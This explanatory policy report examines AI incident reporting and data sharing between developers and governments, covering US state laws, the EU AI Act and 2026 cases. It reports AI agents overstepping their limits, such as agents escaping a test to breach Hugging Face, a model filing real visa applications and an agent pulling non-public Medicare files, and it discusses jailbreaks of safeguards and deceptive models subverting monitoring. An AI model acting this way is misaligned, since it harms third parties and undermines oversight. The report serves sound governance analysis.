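# Sharing AI misuse and failure data between developers and government during emergencies

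## What developers and governments need to tell each other in an AI emergency

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, keep records of what users asked a model to do, what the model did and where its safeguards failed. Outsiders cannot see these records, but in an emergency they need parts of them quickly. A model may be helping someone carry out a cyberattack, or an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers over many steps, with little supervision) may have done something nobody asked it to do. The government that could limit the damage, the organisation being harmed and the rival company whose model has the same flaw may all be unaware of the cause. Developers also need information from governments, since an intelligence service may know that a hostile group is using a model when the model's developer does not. Voluntary agreements,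 reporting laws and official guidance now cover parts of this exchange, and many of these date only from 2025 and 2026.

Suppose a developer discovers a "jailbreak", a way of defeating its model's safeguards, that also works on models from several other companies. The developer can test a fix on its own model and search its own logs for customers who have already used the jailbreak. It cannot search the logs of the other companies, which do not know that their models are vulnerable. A government may know who is looking for such methods, and it has legal powers that no company has. If someone has already used the jailbreak to break into a hospital's network, the hospital has evidence that the developer lacks. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, likewise points out that when a vendor runs an agent,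 the vendor has the record of the agent's steps, while the affected company has the logs of the systems the agent touched.

In June 2026, shortly after the US developer Anthropic released a model named Fable 5, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards meant to restrict its use for cyberattacks. According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which compiles reports from several American outlets, Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on a Thursday, and officials then spent nearly 24 hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic disputed this, saying the company was given 90 minutes to comply and had not previously been told of a national security threat. On Friday 12 June, the government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable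 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm without specific details of the concern, and that the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that nobody in the White House had ever raised this with it. If so, nobody tested the government's suspicion against Anthropic's usage logs.

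### Misuse data and failure data

Misuse data covers the accounts, prompts, methods and targets of people who use a model to cause harm. Failure data is information about a model or its safeguards going wrong, such as a jailbreak, an action the model took without instruction, or the theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in practice the model itself). Amazon's finding was failure data, while the suspicion about a China-linked group was misuse data and called for a separate conversation with different people.

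Misuse data is most useful to someone who can stop a person or protect a target. That means the police, an intelligence agency, the intended victim, or another developer to whom a banned user may turn next. Because the data names people, some of whom may be innocent, privacy law is a major constraint on sharing it. Failure data is most useful to someone who can repair the flaw or who has the same flaw, such as a rival developer, a technical agency, or the owner of a system that an AI agent has entered. It seldom needs to include names, but it may contain trade secrets or enough detail to repeat the attack. For example, a rival needs to know how a jailbreak works but not which customer tried it, while the police can do little with the jailbreak itself. A single event will often produce both kinds of data, and a developer that sends the whole file to everyone will reveal users' identities to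 some recipients who don't need them and a dangerous method to others who don't need it.

US officials have so far relied mainly on a different distinction. *AI Incident Management*, a set of workshop slides by M. S. Raunak and Peter Cihon of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, separates attacks on an AI system from harm that comes out of one (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). Attacks include model theft and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read. The other category covers misuse and malfunction, so it includes both a state using many accounts to run cyber operations and a model that hallucinates. The distinction is useful to a team responding to an incident, which has to know whether an intruder has compromised the system. It is less useful for deciding whom to tell, because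 a list of a hostile state's accounts and a report of a model's hallucinations would go to almost entirely different recipients. NIST may still use the same distinction in its main incident-response guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and lists AI-specific information sharing as another topic for NIST to examine.

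### Sharing, reporting and response

People also conflate three activities that the Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes and compares along four dimensions. The Forum (FMF) is the industry non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share threat information.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
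|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Joint learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

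Sharing, reporting and response can each fail in a different way. Sharing depends on trust, because a company that expects a penalty for what it discloses will disclose less. Companies would also hold back in a sharing forum if joining it could itself trigger a legal duty to report. Reporting depends on how an incident is defined. If the definition is too broad, serious cases get lost among trivial ones, and if it is too vague, each company reports something different. Response depends on preparation, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report does not give the authority any capacity to act on the reports it receives.

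The companies behind this brief would have to file the reports, so they would benefit from the narrow definitions and longer deadlines it asks for. They argue that an early report will be unreliable if the rules assume the company has already found the root cause. That is a fair objection to requiring a full analysis within a day. It is a weak objection to requiring a first notice, a short message that something has happened, because a company can send one before it knows the cause.

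A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is also hard to classify under this scheme. The FMF describes sharing as something participants generally do in anticipation of future risks, not in reaction to a particular event. But a developer that warns its rivals about a method already in use is reacting to an event, in a hurry, to help contain the damage. The warning resembles sharing because it passes between developers, but its timing makes it resemble response. If the law counts the event as reportable, the developer must also give the same facts to an authority, in another form and perhaps at another speed. The distinction between sharing, reporting and response is useful for designing institutions, but during an emergency one team will probably do all three.

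### Control incidents and near misses

Some emergencies have no attacker. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guidance introduced the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's word for AI. According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator used to set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight of it. Those limits may be explicit or implicit. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

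The agencies compare control incidents with the older idea of a cybersecurity incident. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or the information on it is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can be both, as when an agent acting on its own breaks into another company's network. An event can also be a control incident without being a cybersecurity incident. The guidance's examples include unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outsiders, and movement of physical machinery.

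A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows the difference fairly clearly. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes a model that was being tested on filling in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on a live State Department website, filing 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. There was hardly any harm and no cybersecurity incident in the usual sense, but the model had crossed from a test into a live government process. As Hoefer notes, an event can meet the definition without affecting anyone beyond the developer.

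The definition depends mostly on the word "uninstructed." According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. An agent that obeys a prompt injection, or that runs on a model with a planted backdoor, counts as following instructions, so its conduct falls outside the definition. So does the jailbreak described at the start of this discussion. The executive writing in TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot. For the victim it is one, since a hospital with wiped records has the same problem whoever gave the order. Engineers have better reason to want the distinction, because a model that exceeds its task requires a different remedy from an attacker who has learned to steer it.

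The definition depends on whether an agent acted unprompted or followed a planted instruction, which investigators may be slow to establish because they must reconstruct everything the agent read. In the first hours, a developer may know only that the agent has done something alarming. The definition therefore works better for classifying an event afterwards than for deciding whether to report it. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force set up in the same month, has a wider remit that Hoefer describes as also covering breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

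The industry and the agencies roughly agree that reporting near misses should be voluntary. The FMF wants developers to report them through voluntary channels because, it argues, mandatory reporting with a very wide trigger would discourage early warnings. The federal guidance invites developers to report them voluntarily to NIST and the NSA.

### What an emergency changes

A developer can ordinarily finish its investigation before it tells anyone, but in an emergency it has to report while the facts are still incomplete, which can lead to overreaction as easily as to neglect. Anthropic and the government spent two weeks examining the Amazon finding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, and that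 every model tested could produce the one piece of attack code at issue. The jailbreak itself was not shown to work on those other models, but they had the ability it was supposed to unlock. This was the most useful fact for judging how much danger the jailbreak added, and it became available only after the shutdown. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

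The two sides also had no common measure of severity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly argued that the bypass was narrow, but officials were not persuaded. The FMF has since drafted a severity scale, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and advises against relying on it yet. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* lists the scale's four components, each scored from zero to three: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of attacks it opens, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. Added capability matters most, and it scores zero if existing models or tools already offer as much. Based on the findings that The Decoder reports, the June jailbreak would probably have scored at or near zero for added capability. But someone would have had to test the other models during the emergency to establish that score.

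Delay does more harm than usual in an AI emergency. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, MeriTalk reports. But when one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, the company did not notice for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, by TechRadar's count. The Philadelphia delay was mostly in detection, since Anthropic told the police within days or at most a couple of weeks of finding the tip. A stricter notification deadline would have done little to shorten the 72 days. During that time the police had the tip, but the evidence of where it came from was in Anthropic's records.

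An emergency also leaves no time to negotiate the terms of sharing or build the mechanisms for it. Before a company gives sensitive material to a competitor or an agency, its lawyers will want to settle who may see it, what the recipient may do with it, and whether the recipient may pass it on. If the recipient is a competitor, they must also consider antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum had to create both legal and technical mechanisms before its members could exchange anything candidly, and it lists legal ambiguity among the factors that undermine sharing.

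### Agreement, law or neither

How quickly a developer can share information therefore depends heavily on the arrangements already in place. Sharing is easiest under a standing agreement, such as the one FMF members signed in March 2025, which covers jailbreaks. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) rests on the same idea. Firms in one sector, such as banking, use it to pool threat information with each other and with government, under rules they accept on joining. The US government plans an ISAC for AI. But an agreement covers only those who have joined it. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the FMF, but as of May 2026 the FMF was still exploring how to share with governments, and the firm behind Kimi K2.7 is not a member.

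Even without an agreement, the law may require or permit disclosure. California, for example, requires large frontier developers to report what its statute calls critical safety incidents. US communications law permits, but does not require, certain service providers to give user content to the government when they believe in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury. Governments can also use legal power to make a developer act without giving it useful information. The June directive, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes as the first known use of export controls of its kind, required Anthropic to act at once but contained almost no information that would have helped it find a misuser or fix a flaw.

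In the remaining condition, no agreement exists and no law fits. The developer must then work out during the incident whom to call, what it may safely disclose, and whether the recipient will keep it confidential. American developers were near this position even with their own government for a few days in October 2026. The Super Intelligence Force said that they must disclose incidents immediately, and according to Hoefer, it put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for doing so only afterwards.

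One incident can put a developer in all three conditions at once. A developer that finds a jailbreak that works on models across the industry may have an agreement with five rivals, a duty to a state authority, and no arrangement with a foreign competitor or with a hospital whose network is down.

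## Deciding whether an event must be reported, and by when

A developer must report an event to an authority only if the event fits a legal definition, and the developer has to judge that first, usually with incomplete facts. In the United States, three state laws define which events count. No federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped from a test (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026), although the White House demanded immediate disclosure in October. The European Union's definition is broader, and its AI Office has opened an investigation into an incident that may not meet even that definition.

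### The definition that three states share

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and all three define a critical safety incident in the same terms. The definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has four categories:

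1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

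Two of these depend on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

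The first three categories therefore apply only once somebody has suffered harm. If a thief copies a model's weights but has not yet used them, the theft is not a critical safety incident, although that is probably when a government could help most. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines the same term more broadly, so that weight theft also counts if it causes only property damage. So a company may have no duty under California's Business and Professions Code to report an event that is a critical safety incident under the state's Labor Code.

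The statutes do not specify how much harm is required for the second category. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) takes it to be the full statutory figure of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. That seems the natural reading, since the risk that has to materialise is by definition a risk of that size.

Most misuse also falls outside the definition. In the earlier hospital example, an attacker enters the network with the help of a jailbroken model. If the attacker supervises the model, the clause on cyberattacks does not apply, because it covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The attack would probably not be a critical safety incident even if it cost a billion dollars. The jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 would not have been one either, because nobody had shown that it had injured anyone. California's legislature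 wrote in the act's preamble that reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but under the definition it adopted, developers would file most reports only after people had been killed or injured.

### The European definition

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Article 3, which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes, defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

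- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

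This definition also requires harm, but far less of it. Suppose someone uses a model's advice to kill one person with poison. The death would not count under the state laws, because it falls well short of 50 casualties and nobody lost control of the model, but it could count under the EU definition, since the model may have indirectly led to it. The EU definition is stricter in one respect, because the word "irreversible" could exclude an attack that shuts down a power grid for three days if engineers then fully restore it and nobody dies or suffers serious harm in the meantime.

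The two articles also differ in scope. Article 3 defines incidents involving AI systems, while Article 55 binds the providers of models. Other companies often build these models into their own systems, so a model's provider may not see the harm directly. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft guide to reporting serious incidents, does not resolve this mismatch because it covers the separate duty for high-risk systems and expressly excludes the duty on model providers.

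The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show compliance in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity, then an update every four weeks until they have resolved it, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. To learn of harm they don't observe directly, they must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and downstream developers a clear way to report incidents.

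According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code's timelines apply even if a signatory only reasonably suspects that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

### The deadlines

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
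| | 24 hours | Discovery that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | As above |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | An office of the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
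| | 24 hours, in addition | As in California | An appropriate authority, such as the police | As above |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| | 24 hours | As in California | An appropriate authority, such as the police | As above |
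| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | A serious incident | AI Office | Requests for information, access to models and recalls, since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days by severity, then updates and a final report | A serious incident | AI Office | Through the Act |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline came from a late compromise. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, and both her proposal and the California law required a report only when an incident had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislative leaders won the shorter deadline and a duty to report when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

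The second change probably matters more. A developer in California can argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident while it is still investigating, so the 15 days have not begun. That argument is much harder to make under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which starts the reporting period as soon as the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But the developer still has to learn those facts, which took Anthropic 72 days in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

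The statutes do put some indirect pressure on companies to look for incidents. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it identifies critical safety incidents, and the state can fine the developer for not following it. A company that promised to review its agents' activity every day but didn't would be in breach even if no incident occurred.

The 24-hour rule applies when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so there must already be a critical safety incident. Under a literal reading, a developer that finds a user planning an attack for the next morning has no duty under this rule, because nobody has yet been hurt and the model has deceived no one. The rule helps mainly when one injury has occurred and more may follow. A court or regulator might read it more broadly, but a company's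 lawyers could not count on that during an emergency.

Infobae (2026) reports that DIGIT, the office that will enforce New York's RAISE Act, says the 24-hour notice is required in addition to the full report. DIGIT opened a portal on 10 November 2026 where large developers must register before the law takes effect, and members of the public will also be able to report suspected incidents. California's statute makes its 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one but does not explain how the two duties relate.

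All three states require every frontier developer to report, but they can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) sets out New York's fines, which match those in Illinois. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue for any company that a state can fine. The fines alone are unlikely to persuade a developer to report an event that could bring lawsuits, a congressional inquiry or the suspension of a product.

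A developer may eventually be able to avoid filing separately in each state. Each law allows it to comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, provided that the federal reporting standard is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. New York would still require a copy of every report at the same time as the federal authorities receive it. Illinois also requires that the federal rules mandate independent audits, so voluntary guidance such as NIST's is unlikely to qualify there.

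### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, some of the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out from beginning to end. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

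If the breach had been reportable and all three state laws had been in force, the deadline would have been 23 July in New York and Illinois and 4 August in California. OpenAI made its public statement before either date. The longer delay was the nine days OpenAI took to discover the attack, which none of these deadlines would have shortened. It remained unclear whether any government was entitled to a report or had to rely on the company's willingness to give one.

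Three of the state categories are easy to rule out, because the breach caused no reported death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. That leaves the category on deceptive models, which Arnold and Llerena go through element by element, starting with deception. The agents had bypassed restrictions that OpenAI placed on them and, as Arnold and Llerena understood it in July, were trying to complete the test with stolen information. One could call that deceiving the developer, or simply using every available means to do their assigned task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public record did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

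The exception for evaluations is easier to deal with because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. The breach happened during an evaluation that OpenAI had designed to measure offensive cyber skills on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, so they consider this element arguably met.

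They find the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest to satisfy. They accept that greater skill at autonomous cyberattacks raises the potential for harm, but note that most improvements in AI do too. An incident with limited financial losses and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties that the statute describes.

The case for this element is stronger than they allow. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as two ways a catastrophe could happen, and the breach had features of both. Someone would still have to show that the breach revealed a materially greater chance of harm on the scale the statute requires, and experts could disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact of the incident.

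California's officials concluded that the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold.

California would have learned very little from a mandatory report anyway. The state's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's voluntary statement already covered most of this. Arnold and Llerena list the questions that still needed answers, including how OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, how quickly it alerted those affected, and whether any of the harm was continuing. None of these questions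 are on the form. The developer must also assert in writing that the event was a critical safety incident, which is awkward for a company that is unsure and wants to report out of caution.

California has another source of information about unreleased models, which doesn't depend on an incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The duty applies only if the company has made an assessment, and Arnold and Llerena warn that where a law sets no minimum requirements for assessments, a company has an incentive to do fewer or less thorough ones.

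In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach, and the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, Fischer and Presta report. They doubt that OpenAI had to report the breach, since it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. The case for required reporting would be stronger if a breach exposed Europeans' personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in EU law. But Fischer and Presta note that most known attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data.

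The timing also complicates the case. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's public statement. When Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026, it was unclear whether the duty to report had applied, and they reported no outcome from the investigation.

Both authorities started with definitions that fit the breach poorly. California's officials found that the breach did not meet their threshold. The AI Office received a notification that OpenAI may not have been required to send, found it inadequate and began an investigation. The power to ask further questions may prove more useful for learning what happened at OpenAI than a perfectly drafted definition, depending on what the investigation produces.

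### How low the threshold should be

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the state laws are circular. A developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception, or showed an increased risk to the public, until someone has investigated it. A report is meant to start that investigation, but the laws require a report only if the answers are already known. And where the trigger is mass death or a billion dollars of damage, the government will learn of the event without a report.

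Arnold and Llerena propose basing the duty to report on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Companies would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or cyberattacks, or that exposed a failure of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if they harmed nobody. They argue that because the existing reports are so short, the law can require them for a wide range of events and keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

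GovAI reaches a similar conclusion from how the public learned of the incidents of 2026. The information came from independent researchers, AI companies' own announcements, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Because several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting, GovAI takes this pattern as a sign of important gaps in the requirements. The brief recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the more serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on what data developers must preserve.

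The state laws already partly cover internal use. Their definitions are not limited to released models, and the reporting forms include questions about internal use. The Hugging Face breach still fell outside SB 53 because the law sets a high threshold for harm and risk. Adding internal use to the law without lowering that threshold would not have changed this case. Better tracing of agents might have, since it could have shortened the nine days OpenAI took to recognise its agents' work.

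In a May 2026 brief, published before the breach, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned against triggers that are too broad or vague and deadlines that force companies to report prematurely. It wants definitions tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, written with the companies that will have to apply them.

Vagueness is a problem for Arnold and Llerena's proposal. "Unexpected" is at least as hard to define as "deceptive", and a company that expects its agents to misbehave could claim that nothing they do is unexpected. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to refine the criteria as it learns which events are informative, but until it did so, companies would have to guess which events to report.

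Over-reporting is less of a concern for actual incidents than for near misses. Few companies train models above the statutory threshold, and a few dozen short notices a year would not overwhelm a competent office. Near misses could be far more numerous, because a company may run thousands of agents at once, and each failed attempt to get around a restriction might count as a near miss under a loose definition. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise reports and submit some of them periodically, which seems a sensible way to handle near misses. An agency could then see that attempts had doubled in a quarter without receiving a notice for each one.

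The two sides are closer on timing. Arnold and Llerena accept that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may not need an urgent report. Where a quick report would interfere with containing the incident, they suggest a simple notice first and a full account afterwards. They want a lower threshold for reporting but, in many cases, more time to report. The European code already requires reporting in stages, and companies must eventually supply a root-cause analysis, among other things. The FMF's brief does not explain why such a staged system would fail.

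A low threshold can also be precise. For example, the law could require a report whenever a developer's model enters someone else's computer system without the owner's permission. Nobody would have to decide whether the model had been deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe had increased. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach and an incident described by Fischer and Presta, in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public about that incident nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. A comparable rule for stolen weights could apply whenever a copy left the developer's control. Such rules would miss other kinds of failure, such as the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted through a public website. But they would meet the FMF's demand for specific criteria, and reporting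 would not have to wait for casualties.

The FMF would leave near misses out of any duty to report, because it fears that a broad duty would discourage companies from sharing early warnings. GovAI would include near misses and test safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary reporting also discourages companies from sharing information, because those that volunteer it attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

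California's law provides no early opportunity to revisit its definition of a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this duty does not cover that definition. The state's first annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed is due the same day, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and may have little to cover because the Hugging Face breach was below the threshold. New York's office must include any recommended changes to its law in an annual report from 2028, and the agency in Illinois must do the same from 2029.

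## Giving the first notice when no channel exists

When a developer's agent has entered a server belonging to a hospital or a foreign government, the developer often has no designated office to notify, as it would under a reporting law. It has to find someone who can act and convince them that the message is real, while still knowing little about what happened. OpenAI had to do this with the Australian government in September 2026, and Anthropic with the Philadelphia police and the US State Department in October. The Australian prime minister and the Philadelphia police both called the way they learned of the incidents "unacceptable".

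### What the message should contain

The notice should go to someone with authority to act on it, for example by taking a server offline, changing its passwords or discarding a false document. In a large organisation that person probably works in the security team and may never see mail sent to the address on the public website. If the developer cannot identify the right team, the country's cyber security agency may know whom to contact. Writing to and telephoning both the organisation and the agency takes little effort. The developer should ask for an acknowledgement and, if none comes within an hour or so, assume that nobody has read the message and try someone else.

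An unexpected message about an AI agent breaking into a government server looks a lot like a hoax or a phishing attempt, and a link or an attachment makes it look more like phishing. The developer can instead refer the recipient to a telephone number on the developer's website, which the recipient can find without relying on the message. The developer can also include a detail that the recipient can check in its own records, such as the exact time of the access or the name of a file that the agent created.

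The developer should then separate what it has confirmed from what it suspects and what it has not checked. If it tells a hospital only that it has found "no evidence" of access to patient records, the hospital cannot tell whether the developer has searched every log or barely started. The hospital needs to know that to decide whether to begin its own search right away.

The recipient will have questions that the first notice can't answer, so the notice needs to name a contact who is available at any hour and has authority to release logs. It also needs to give a time for the next update. Otherwise, the recipient can't tell whether silence means there is no news or nobody is working on the problem. It is also useful to include when the developer plans to go public, because the recipient may have to prepare its own statement.

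The following notice is the author's illustration, with an imaginary developer writing to an imaginary hospital:

> This is an urgent security notice. At 03:10 UTC today, an AI agent run by [developer] entered your appointments server without permission and created a file named test-4471.txt. We have confirmed that the agent read configuration files, and we suspect it copied one password. We have not yet checked whether it reached patient records or your other servers. We stopped the agent at 05:40 UTC and have kept its logs. Please change the server's passwords now. To verify this message, find the file, then call the security number on our website and quote case 118. The duty lead answers at any hour and can release the logs. We will send an update at 10:00 UTC, whatever we have found. We plan no public statement before Friday.

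The notice leaves out the cause, the name of the model and the technique the agent used. The hospital can change its passwords without these details, and a developer that waits to establish them delays the request to do so. The technique may also be too dangerous to email to an unfamiliar address.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). An agent running on the model went to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures from Australia's national health insurance system, and obtained both public and non-public files. The site belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI found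 no evidence that the agent had read individual patients' records.

Most of the sequence below comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The entry for 1 September comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. The entry for 22 September and the call to the signals directorate on 15 September come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Antena 3 and Bot Mutiny both relay the Guardian's reporting. Times are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

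- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 am: The agent enters the portal.
- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, which it found in a review prompted by the Hugging Face incident.
- 1 September: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and does not mention the breach.
- 10 September, 2.42 am: OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public.
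- 11 September, 2.12 pm: The agency's security staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- 14 September: They begin testing whether the vulnerability is real and start work on securing the system.
- 15 September: They confirm the vulnerability, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security.
- About 19 September: The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.
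- 22 September: Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time.
- 24 September: The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach.

Sources differ on some of these dates. Most give 18 June for the breach, the US date when the agent got in. The widely quoted figure of 84 days counts from that date to the Australian date of the email. Using Australian dates for both events, the gap was 83 days. OpenAI has said it identified the activity in "mid-August", while the tabled documents show that its security team knew by 12 August and possibly earlier.

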